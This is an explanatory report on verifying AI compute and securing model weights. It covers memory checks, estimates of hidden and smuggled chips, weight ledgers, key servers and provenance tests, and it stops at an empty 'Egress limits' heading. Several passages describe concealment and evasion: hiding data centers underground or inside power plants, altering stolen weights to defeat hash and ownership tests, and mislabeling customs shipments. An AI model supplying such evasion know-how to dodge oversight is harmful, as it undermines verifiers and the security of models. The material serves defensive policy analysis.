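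Large training runs are harder to sample than conversations with a chatbot. Each server depends on numbers from the others, so nobody can rerun an hour of one server's work without a record of what it received. Taps between the chips could supply that record, but this would require storing far more data.

The verifier must trust the cluster that reruns the workloads, and the operator must trust it not to leak the model. A neutral facility might satisfy both, but someone would have to build and guard it. It would also need the same types of chips as the sites it checked, or its timings would be hard to compare with theirs.

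### Memory checks

A model has to be in a chip's memory (80 gigabytes on an H100) to run there, so a verifier could also check what the memory contains. The operator would declare what should be there at a given moment, including the declared job's weights and temporary results, and fill the rest with data chosen by the verifier. The verifier would then ask for a hash of the contents at an unpredictable time and allow little time for the answer. If another model were using part of the memory, the answer should be wrong or late.

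These checks would take little computing time. Sending all 80 gigabytes of a chip's memory over a 400-gigabit link takes about 1.6 seconds, so one full check a day would interrupt the chip for only about 0.002% of the time. Calculating a hash inside the server avoids sending the data at all. But a check shows only what was in memory at that moment, so the verifier would need to run enough checks to make a brief, undeclared job risky.

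It is harder to get a reading of the memory that the verifier can trust. If the chip reports on itself, the verifier must trust its security features, and current ones are probably hackable. Cankaya and colleagues mention proposals for tamper-proof enclosures around AI chips and for chiplets, small additional chips that would monitor the traffic to and from memory. The chiplets would have to come with new hardware, so they would not help with the millions of chips already in use.

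### What exists in late 2026

Much of the basic equipment is already for sale, but combining it into a system that rival parties could trust is mostly still a matter of research:

| Check | Already available | Still a proposal or design |
|---|---|---|
| Usage audit | Allocation logs and invoices | A system of accredited auditors |
| Power accounting | Electricity meters | An agreed way to estimate computation from the readings |
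| Network taps | Passive splitters | Taps across a cluster that both sides trust |
| Recording input and output | Hash functions and prototypes for cleaning up traffic | The complete gateway device |
| Rerunning samples | Ordinary AI servers | A secure facility and rules for acceptable differences |
| Memory checks | Security features on some chips | Independent memory monitors |

The American rule can rely only on the information in the middle column. When the 90-day period ends in February 2027, BIS will be able to ask for customers' names, owners, contracts and chip-hours. Those records may be enough to establish that a Chinese company rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, but they will be much less useful if the customer of record is a Malaysian company that says it is training its own model.

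## How much compute could remain outside the accounts?

Rental records, network taps and reruns of declared work apply only to sites that the verifier knows about. If a company left a building full of chips out of its opening inventory, its ledger would still balance. To judge whether the accounts are complete, the verifier needs evidence from outside them, such as what chips the factories made, who bought them and which buildings could house them.

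### From factory output to known owners

Production is a good place to start because few firms are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculations, and dominates the packaging that joins them to their high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build today.

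A verifier with access to these firms could check one firm's output against another's. Suppose a factory processes 100,000 silicon wafers a year, each with 60 chips, and its owner reports that 80% of them work. That makes 4.8 million working chips. If 84% actually work, the factory has another 240,000 that it could sell off the books. But if each chip needs five stacks of memory, someone must have bought 1.2 million extra stacks, and the memory makers should have records of those sales. Anyone diverting chips would therefore have to falsify the accounts of at least two companies, probably in different countries.

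Outsiders have less information. In *AI Chip Owners*, the research group Epoch AI estimates total sales from company disclosures, analysts' figures and media reports, then uses similar sources to divide the chips among owners. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from this work, in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips have a known owner and about 3 million (15%) have a known site. Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown.

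Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) puts 1 million H100-equivalents at about 5% of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. If the units are H100-equivalents, the number of physical chips would be different, which matters to an inspector who counts them.

The same changelog shows how uncertain such estimates are. In April 2026, Epoch found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The mistake had added about 1 million nonexistent H100-equivalents, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 H100s. If Koopmanschap and Barten took their figures before the correction, their 3.36 million includes the same mistake.

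The stock has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's total was just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which has summaries up to November, reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it supplies to Google. The current total must therefore be well above 20 million.

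### Unknown owners and hidden chips

A hidden chip is one that its holder would leave out of a declaration even if the law required it. A chip whose owner Epoch doesn't know is not necessarily hidden, since the owner may be a university or a small cloud provider that would answer if a regulator asked. The "Other" category in Epoch's charts also includes companies such as Tesla, whose holdings Epoch can estimate with confidence, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

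Conversely, a chip with a known owner may still be hidden. Nvidia said it had counted the chips owned by Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips with a known buyer but no known location. There may be an innocent explanation, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

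Most chips without a known location are probably not hidden. At least 12.7 million H100-equivalents belong to companies that Epoch has named but are at sites it has not identified. Many of these chips may not be installed yet. Installation can take weeks or months, and if sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold was delivered in the latest three months. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so a regulator could locate most of the stock by getting complete site lists from these five companies.

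Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million and leave about a million without a known owner. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Even this limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s at 40% utilization could do 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. The limit also depends on the named owners declaring all their chips. A government could order a well-known company to leave 100,000 chips out of its declaration, and those chips would still be counted among the 15.7 million with a known owner.

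### Finding a site by its cooling and power

If sales records don't lead to a hidden site, the verifier has to look for the building. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the main signs are cooling equipment and power use.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW). It normally has large water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers, which Koopmanschap and Barten say are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. The building may cover only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside such a small building would therefore look unusual.

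Smaller sites are much less distinctive. The last column gives the time each would need to reach the European threshold at 40% utilization:

| H100s | Power | Cooling | What has similar equipment or power use | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | About 10 months |
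| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial customers | About 8 years |

A site with 100 H100s can fit in a 12-meter container. A site with 1,000 is more worrying because it could train a model at the European threshold within a year and still look like the back of a supermarket from the outside.

Electricity records can narrow the search. Data centers use a steady amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount. The United States alone also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power records with satellite images because they consider the two independent. But a refrigerated warehouse has both large cooling equipment and a steady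 load, so the two methods will sometimes flag the same building by mistake.

More efficient chips will make hidden compute harder to find. Scher and Thiergart report that computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site could hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents after five years, and a site with 10,000 would need only 1 MW. A verifier that could still find only sites above 10 MW would miss clusters ten times as powerful as before. Some of this growth has already happened, since the H100 dates from 2022.

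### Clymer's classifier

The 10 MW limit depends heavily on one test. Joshua Clymer (2025) wrote a program that classifies satellite images by whether they show a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognized every data center above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four below it. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW and included a small university cluster.

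Four sites are very little evidence, because a program that could recognize half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites the program recognized, so its perfect score on them is hard to interpret. If there were only ten, it might still miss a quarter of all large sites.

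They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open-source analysis. That analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but not that smaller ones are undetectable. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

The false-alarm rate also matters, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not report it. If the program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false alarms, and someone would have to check each by other means.

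Searching a whole country is also harder than classifying an image already chosen for study. Epoch first looks for sites through news, rumors and existing databases. It warns that some data centers will be too obscure to find this way and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The 100 MW figure is ten times the capacity at which Clymer's program began to fail.

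### Deliberate concealment

All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if someone were actively concealing sites, a verifier could not rule out hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They call the range very uncertain and say the question needs more research.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could hide a data center by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or putting it inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment would attract no attention. It could also power the data center off the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred MW.

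Other kinds of surveillance also have weaknesses. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but a state can refuse to let them fly over. Internet monitoring reveals little because the chips in a cluster exchange most of their data inside the building, and the operator can disconnect the cluster from outside networks. Seismic sensors can detect vibrations from underground fans and compressors, but only from nearby, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding a site. The operator can also dampen the vibrations.

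### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Smuggling to China is the best-documented way chips have left the accounts. Combining two methods, Epoch estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One method begins with alleged cases of diversion, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for half of these and Megaspeed for nearly 40%. Epoch reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about 25% of diversion is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. This method gives a median of 530,000. The detection rate is the weak point, and Epoch based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. With everything else unchanged, a rate of 10% gives a total eight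 times as high as a rate of 80%.

The other method estimates sales inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000. The two medians are close, but each method's range is so wide that this could be a coincidence.

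Earlier estimates are somewhat lower:

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025, and Epoch borrowed much of its sales method from CNAS. CNAS (2025) also tried a more direct check by searching three Chinese online marketplaces. It found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

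Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about a fifth of the 3.36 million under "other owners," and its upper estimate is nearly half. But some smuggled chips may not be in that group, because they would appear under the company that first bought them. The 1.12 million attributed to China probably excludes smuggled chips, since it is close to Epoch's estimate of what China bought legally or made itself. Epoch added smuggled chips to its ownership data only on April 30, 2026. If all 660,000 had previously been under "other owners," about 2.7 million would remain there for reasons other than smuggling.

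The Chinese government may also be able to find smuggled chips, since it could look up the same online advertisements that researchers found. If China joined an agreement, it could require the chips' owners to declare them.

### Informants, suppliers and customs

People who know about a hidden site may reveal it even if satellites can't find it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simpler and closer to ready than most technical checks, but say how well they work depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Suppose each insider has a 2% chance of reporting the site in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 98% with 200 insiders, 64% with 50, and 18% with ten. A state that chose only loyal staff and watched them closely could make these chances much lower.

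Rewards might encourage more insiders to report undeclared compute. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement. Because a state might stop its employees from contacting a verifier, Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews. Verifiers wouldn't know whom to interview at an undeclared site, but they could ask staff at declared sites about colleagues who had moved to other projects.

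Supplier records work best for large purchases. Epoch lists an alleged diversion of about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million. A bank or server builder is likely to notice an order of that size from an unknown company, but 100 chips at the same price would cost only $2.5 million. Buyers can also use shell companies, as in the Super Micro case. A verifier could compare chip sales with sales of the cooling equipment and transformers that a hidden site would need, although many ordinary buildings use the same equipment.

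Customs data provide another check, because the exporting and importing countries should both record a shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries may classify or value goods differently, however, so the gap does not prove smuggling. Some of these chips may be in the cases Epoch had already counted, so the gap should not be added to the 660,000. Smugglers could defeat this check by labeling the servers as something else in both countries.

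An inspection can confirm or dismiss a suspicion, but inspectors need a short list of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers above 1 MW. If each team visits two sites a week, seeing them all in a year would take 13 teams at the low end of that range and about 300 at the high end. Operators can also move small sites before inspectors arrive, since a truck can take away a container with 100 chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a state refuses an inspection, other parties could presume a violation, as in nuclear agreements.

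### New production and old chips

Tracking every new chip prevents the hidden stock from growing, so its share of the total shrinks as production continues. Suppose 1 million of 20 million H100-equivalents are hidden when tracking begins, and the total stock then grows 2.5 times a year. The last column shows what happens if 3% of new production escapes tracking:

| Years after tracking begins | Total stock | Hidden share if all new chips are tracked | Untracked share if 3% of new chips are not |
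|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 50 million | 2% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 125 million | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 312 million | 0.3% | 3.1% |

An agreement that limited chip production would slow this decline. At the failure rate in the earlier examples, 98% of the hidden chips would still work after five years, though older chips may fail faster. They would mainly become less competitive, because new chips could do the same work with about a tenth of the power. A million old H100s could still complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in a month, and better algorithms would let the same run produce a more capable model. The shrinking share therefore reassures a state worried about falling behind a rival more than one worried about a model reaching a fixed level of capability.

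A registry led by the United States would not cover chips that Chinese companies make, which limits the argument further. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. The 3% in the table is a rough allowance for these chips. With that allowance, the untracked share never falls below 3%, and the untracked amount grows from 1 million to nearly 10 million H100-equivalents in three years.

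Outsiders could detect some of these chips. Epoch estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center. Sales of foreign memory and chip-making machines would also help a verifier estimate Huawei's total output. But neither source would give the serial numbers or locations of individual chips. To get those, a verifier would need China to keep its own registry and let others check it.

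## Can copies of model weights be counted?

A verifier can count the copies of model weights that an operator has declared, but no count can rule out others, because any computer that can read the file can copy it. Chips, by contrast, are made in factories, whose records may list even a chip in a hidden building.

The balance equation works for chips because a chip can be in only one place, so a site that has secretly sold 40 chips has 40 fewer. Suppose an operator starts the year with 12 copies of a model, makes five more and deletes three. Its records list 14 copies, and an inspector who checks every listed location finds 14. If an employee has also copied the weights to a private drive, the inspector still finds 14, which matches the records. The inspector could use the equation to detect a missing copy, but a missing copy is usually less dangerous than an unrecorded one.

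Transfers between sites also make copies of weights hard to count. Moving a chip leaves an empty slot in a rack, but sending a file creates a copy, and the original remains until someone deletes it. If nobody does, there are two copies, even though the receiving site's records will look correct.

### A ledger of authorized copies

A ledger of weights can show which authorized copies exist, where they are, who is responsible for each, and whether each is intact, but it cannot show that no other copies exist.

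The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI law, includes a basic system for tracking copies of model weights. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced online by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asks developers to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights. The European Commission says the chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, and the chapter's chairs assumed there would be about five to 15 of them. The registry helps outside verifiers only if they can read it.

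A fuller ledger would record every event in the life of each copy. For an imaginary model, it might begin like this:

| Date | Event | Copy | Hash begins | Format | Location | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Training ends | A | 7f3a | 16-bit | Site 1, storage | Head of training |
| March 5 | Transfer from A | B | 7f3a | 16-bit | Site 2, storage | Site 2 manager |
| March 6 | Compression of B | C | c21e | 4-bit | Site 2, storage | Site 2 manager |
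| March 6 | Loading of C | D | c21e | 4-bit | Site 2, chip memory | Head of operations |
| March 9 | Deletion | B | 7f3a | 16-bit | Site 2, storage | Site 2 manager |

After these entries, an inspector should find A and C in storage and D in the memory of the listed chips. Harack and colleagues describe a registry with one entry per model instead of one per copy. Each entry would record who made the model, how it did in safety tests, and how much compute went into it, including the compute for any earlier models it was built on. A verifier would need both kinds of record to connect a copy at Site 2 with the model's safety tests.

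### Hashes and signed manifests

The hash in the ledger is the same kind of short string that an operator can use to commit to a chip inventory. To check copy A, the inspector recalculates the file's hash and compares it with the ledger. If the two hashes match, none of the weights have changed. Hashing a two-terabyte model takes about half an hour if the computer can read one gigabyte per second.

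*INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on computers around the world, used such checks. Each computer that generated text for the training downloaded the weights in pieces, reassembled them, and compared the file's hash with one from the training computers. If the two differed, it discarded the file. The check detects corrupt or incorrect weights, but a computer that passes it could still send the file to someone else.

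A signed manifest extends the check to a set of files. It lists each file's hash, and the person or system responsible signs it. The signature lets others verify who signed the list and that it has not changed since, but the list may still be incomplete. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that automatically creates a signed manifest of a model, its training data and other files after training. So far, the prototype handles only fairly simple models that work with tables and images.

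An operator might also try to erase an old entry. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests a "model ledger", a tree of hashes with one entry for each saved version of a model. Other systems would keep the hashes they came across and regularly check that the ledger still contained them. These checks would reveal a deleted entry but, as with a chip inventory, not a copy that nobody had recorded.

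### When do two files count as the same model?

A hash identifies an exact file, so changing one weight in a trillion produces a completely different hash, even though the model behaves almost exactly as before. A rule about weights therefore has to specify which changed versions count as the same holding.

A compressed version should count as the same holding. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 reduces a two-terabyte model to 500 gigabytes, usually with a modest loss of quality. The smaller version fits on one server with eight H100s instead of four such servers, so a thief might prefer it. If the operator provides its compression software and settings, the verifier can repeat the compression and check whether the hashes match.

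Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, is harder to classify because it can change a model's behavior while keeping most of what the original training achieved. If a rule requiring permission to send a model abroad covers only the original hash, the operator can fine-tune the model for a minute and send the result without permission. But if every fine-tuned version counts as the same model, the original's safety tests will also count for a version whose safeguards someone has removed. The ledger should therefore give each file its own hash, and a model and all its descendants a shared family number. Custody rules could then apply to the family and safety tests to the individual version.

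Training checkpoints, the versions that developers save during a run, also belong in the family. A 90-day run that saves the weights every two hours produces 1,080 checkpoints, or more than two petabytes for a model of this size. A thief who took the checkpoint from day 89 would have almost the finished model. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a paper on paying for training data, proposes a ledger that could track checkpoints. At each step or checkpoint, the ledger records a commitment to the weights (similar to a hash), test results, and the documents used in training. Each entry is linked to the one before it, so an auditor can detect later changes. The ledger is not designed to prove that each training step was correct.

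Weights split across many machines should count as one copy if the pieces together form a complete model. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 H100s, so an operator might use 32 to leave room for temporary results. Each chip then holds about 3% of the model. The manifest should list the hash of every piece, because a thief could collect the pieces one at a time.

A site with 10,000 H100s could hold 312 complete copies of this model in chip memory, all of which would be lost if the power went off. The ledger should record them as loadings with a start and an end, separately from the copies in storage. Harack and colleagues suggest that chips could keep a permanent log of the hash of every model they load. They also propose sending chips a puzzle that the chips could solve within about 50 milliseconds only if the declared model was already in memory, since loading it would take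 seconds. Nobody has yet designed such a puzzle. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof for reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The proof shows that a score came from the registered weights. Such checks can confirm what a declared copy is doing, but someone with a stolen copy has no reason to take part in them.

A model trained to imitate another should be counted as a separate holding. This process, called distillation, uses the first model's answers as training data, so it can be done without access to that model's weights. A ledger of weights would not record distillation. Harack and colleagues consider tracing such data by tracking everything that all large models produce, but call this "a gargantuan and probably infeasible task". If a rule is meant to limit what models can do, regulators would have to test the imitator's abilities directly.

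### Counting keys instead of copies

An operator can make extra copies much less dangerous by keeping the weights encrypted and controlling the keys. A stolen file is then useless without its key, so the verifier can concentrate on who receives keys. A system could work like this:

1. The operator stores the weights only in encrypted form.
2. A machine that needs to run the model contacts a key server and sends an attestation of its hardware and software.
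3. The server checks the machine against the chip registry and its software against an approved list.
4. The server sends a key that only this machine can use, and records the model, the machine, the software version, the person who approved the request and the expiry time.
5. When the time runs out, the machine must erase the key and the decrypted weights or request a new key.

If each of the 312 copies in chip memory needs a new key every day, the ledger gains 312 entries a day. The verifier can compare these entries with the work the operator has declared.

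The EU's Code contains several parts of this system. It calls for encrypting the weights with at least 256-bit security and storing the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a component that protects them. Machines should decrypt the weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power is off. Developers should also use protected, attested areas of the hardware "as appropriate". The Code's measures for protecting weights in storage and in use do not include a key ledger that outsiders can check.

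Governments have accounted for cryptographic keys for decades. In the US system for communications security material, a central office tracks the most sensitive items by serial number. Managers of local accounts sign for what they receive, take regular inventories and report when they destroy a key, which they often do in front of a witness. A ledger for the keys that decrypt model weights could copy most of these procedures. The government also replaces its keys regularly, so a stolen key exposes only the messages it protected. Replacing keys would protect weights less, because a thief who decrypts them once can keep them permanently.

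Keys are also easy to copy. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, led a spy ring that sold American key lists to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985. He photographed the lists and left the originals in place, so an inventory would have found nothing missing. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes and fits on a scrap of paper. The key server must therefore send each key directly to hardware that can use it without revealing it.

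The method depends on the machine that decrypts the weights. The key server can withhold further keys, but it cannot make a compromised machine erase what it has already decrypted. An attestation is useful only if the machine's signing key is still secret, the approved software has no flaw that leaks weights, and the hardware has no backdoor and can resist physical attack. If any of these conditions fails on even one machine, a thief can obtain an unencrypted copy while the key ledger still looks normal. Current chips may not meet these conditions. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the related problem of verifying where a model is on a machine when the operator tries to disguise it.

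It also matters who runs the key server, because an operator that runs its own could issue a key and leave it out of the ledger. Harack and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement for devices such as weapons. The operator and the verifier would both encrypt the model, so neither could open it alone. They would then load it onto the device in a facility that both had checked, to show that nobody had made another copy. The device's key would come from tiny physical irregularities in its enclosure, and opening the enclosure would destroy the key.

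Of these proposals, this one comes closest to proving that no other copy exists, but it would not rule out copies made before the model was encrypted. Ruling those out would also require both sides to watch the training. Harack and colleagues call the idea speculative and know of no existing hardware or facility that could do it. The device could not accept updates to the model, and its enclosure might not survive ordinary wear.

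### What can an operator prove about deletion?

An operator can prove that one device no longer holds the weights if the verifier knows the device's full capacity. The verifier fills the device with data it has chosen and asks for a hash, as in the memory checks on chips. A four-terabyte drive that still holds four terabytes of that data has no room for a two-terabyte model. The test doesn't work if the drive secretly has six terabytes of space. Shredding the drive avoids that problem, but neither method rules out copies on other devices.

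Destroying the decryption key would make every encrypted copy unusable at once, including forgotten backups and stolen files. The operator would then have to prove that nobody had kept the key or a decrypted copy. This is as difficult as proving that no other copies of the weights exist, and tests of the operator's own equipment can't prove either.

Under the EU's Code, a developer's security duties for a model end when it publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so a false or mistaken claim of deletion could leave a working copy with no protection. The ledger should keep the hashes of deleted copies so that investigators can recognize the files if they turn up later. Even after deleting every copy, a developer that still has the training data and code can train a similar model.

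### Testing a suspect model

If the hash of a file found after a leak matches one in the ledger, investigators know exactly which version it is. A thief can prevent a match by changing the file slightly, so researchers have developed tests for signs of common origin.

The strongest tests of whether two models are related compare their weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same design. Their tests identified all 69 related pairs, even though one of the models had received extra training equal to 37.5% of the original run. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

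Someone can defeat these tests by rearranging the weights without changing what the model does. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another test that first matches corresponding parts of the two models. It worked on every related pair they tried, even after they retrained whole layers from scratch, but it doesn't give an exact probability of a false match. They treat a model that imitates another as independent because it inherits no weights.

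Investigators often can't inspect a suspect model's weights and can only send the model questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that unrelated models rarely do. In one example, a fine-tuned relative gave the original's answer to 39 of 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so for ten. Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of the related ones while wrongly matching 1% of the unrelated ones. At that rate, a search through 1,000 unrelated models would produce about ten false matches, so a match justifies further investigation but doesn't prove theft. The results also assume nobody has altered the suspect model or its interface to evade the test.

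Training order can provide much stronger evidence. Models tend to memorize text better when it appears late in training, and their fine-tuned descendants keep some of this pattern. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). For all but six, the chance that an unrelated model would match the training order so well was at most about one in 100 million. At that level, a search through a million unrelated models would be unlikely to produce even one false match.

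A related test needs only a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) of the suspect's text, but the developer must rerun the last part of training several times with the data in a different order. Without this retraining, the test needs several hundred thousand tokens.

These tests require a record of the original training order, and a dishonest developer could invent one to fit a competitor's model. It would be safer to accept only an order the developer committed to before the suspect model appeared. The training ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* could provide such a record because it lists which documents the developer used at each step.

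*iSeal* (2025) warns of false ownership claims and of thieves who control both the weights and the interface, which lets them defeat unprotected ownership tests. It proposes adding a secret signature to the model during training. Developers could also put a different mark in each site's copy, which might show where a leak began. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review of research on publicly released models, reports that current marks in a model's output text can become undetectable after the model is compressed or fine-tuned.

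Models trained to imitate another model are the hardest to trace. *TokenPrint* (2026) tested models distilled in this way from R1, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It narrowed the origin of each one to a small group of related models, but it was difficult to identify the exact parent within that group from outputs alone.

Even a conclusive match shows only that two models have a common origin. It doesn't show who copied the weights, how many copies there are, or whether the developer gave permission. Investigators also need a suspect model to test, and they may never find one if a thief runs the copy privately.

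## What keeps model weights in custody when they run at many sites?

Counting the copies of a model's weights can't rule out a secret one, so a developer has to control who and what can reach the copies it knows about. This is fairly easy for a copy in storage, which can stay locked away. It is harder at a site that serves users, because the site needs a working copy in chip memory and a connection to the outside world.

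### Security levels

The usual way to describe the security of weights is to name the strongest attacker it would probably stop. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organization RAND. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company of one co-author, says that the report identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attackers could carry out each one. It defined five levels, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* summarizes roughly as follows:

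| Level | What the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate effort or look for any easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the leading cyber powers |

A model is only as secure as the weakest site that holds a complete copy. If a developer protects its own data center to SL4 but rents space in one that reaches only SL2, a thief will target the rented site.

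The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn the top level into requirements for data centers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the know-how behind models and lists 44 ways to attack it. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because someone can pass some of it on in a short conversation. A rival who learned enough might train a similar model without stealing any weights.

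### Fewer copies and fewer people

A developer can start by storing weights in fewer places. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops but would probably move into data centers.

A developer could keep permanent copies of the weights at only one or two sites. Serving sites would receive encrypted weights over a network and decrypt them only into chip memory, so someone who unplugged and stole a server would have no usable copy. But the storage site would have to send the whole model to every serving site after each update, so it would need a fast outgoing connection, which a thief could also try to use. The developer could restrict that connection to a fixed list of destinations, or send encrypted drives by courier.

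Requiring two people to approve access limits what any one employee can do. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access expires automatically.

Suppose 100 employees can request or approve access to the weights, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of taking a bribe or losing control of their account to an attacker. If one person's access is enough to steal the weights, the attacker has a 9.5% chance per year of getting it. If the attacker needs two people, the chance is about 0.5%. Requiring two people helps less if the same trick works on many employees at once, or if people approve requests without reading them.

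Two-person approval also applies only to people who request weights. The servers that run the model load the weights automatically, so an intruder who takes over one may not need anyone's approval.

### Protecting the machines

In the key system described earlier, a machine receives the decryption key only after its hardware and software pass attestation. At a rented site, this check may be the only technical barrier between the weights and the host's staff, who can open the servers and attach equipment to them. Scher and Thiergart discuss a version that Nvidia calls Confidential Computing, which lets a chip run approved software without exposing the data inside, though it may not be secure enough to stop a well-resourced state.

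Logs help investigators find out who reached the weights, which gives an intruder a reason to delete entries. To prevent this, each server can immediately send its entries to a separate system that accepts new ones but doesn't let anyone change old ones. At a rented site, the host should not control this system. Hashes can also link the entries, as in a training ledger, to reveal deletions. Even so, an intruder who controls a server can make it send false entries, and a device that secretly reads data from a cable inside the server will leave no entry.

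Physical security matters because drives are small. Someone who carries a one-terabyte drive out of a building in ten minutes moves data at an average of 13 gigabits per second, faster than many network connections. Guards therefore have to check what leaves the building, and staff should destroy old drives on site. Anthropic also considered attacks such as break-ins to plant surveillance devices and the coercion of employees.

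### Egress limits

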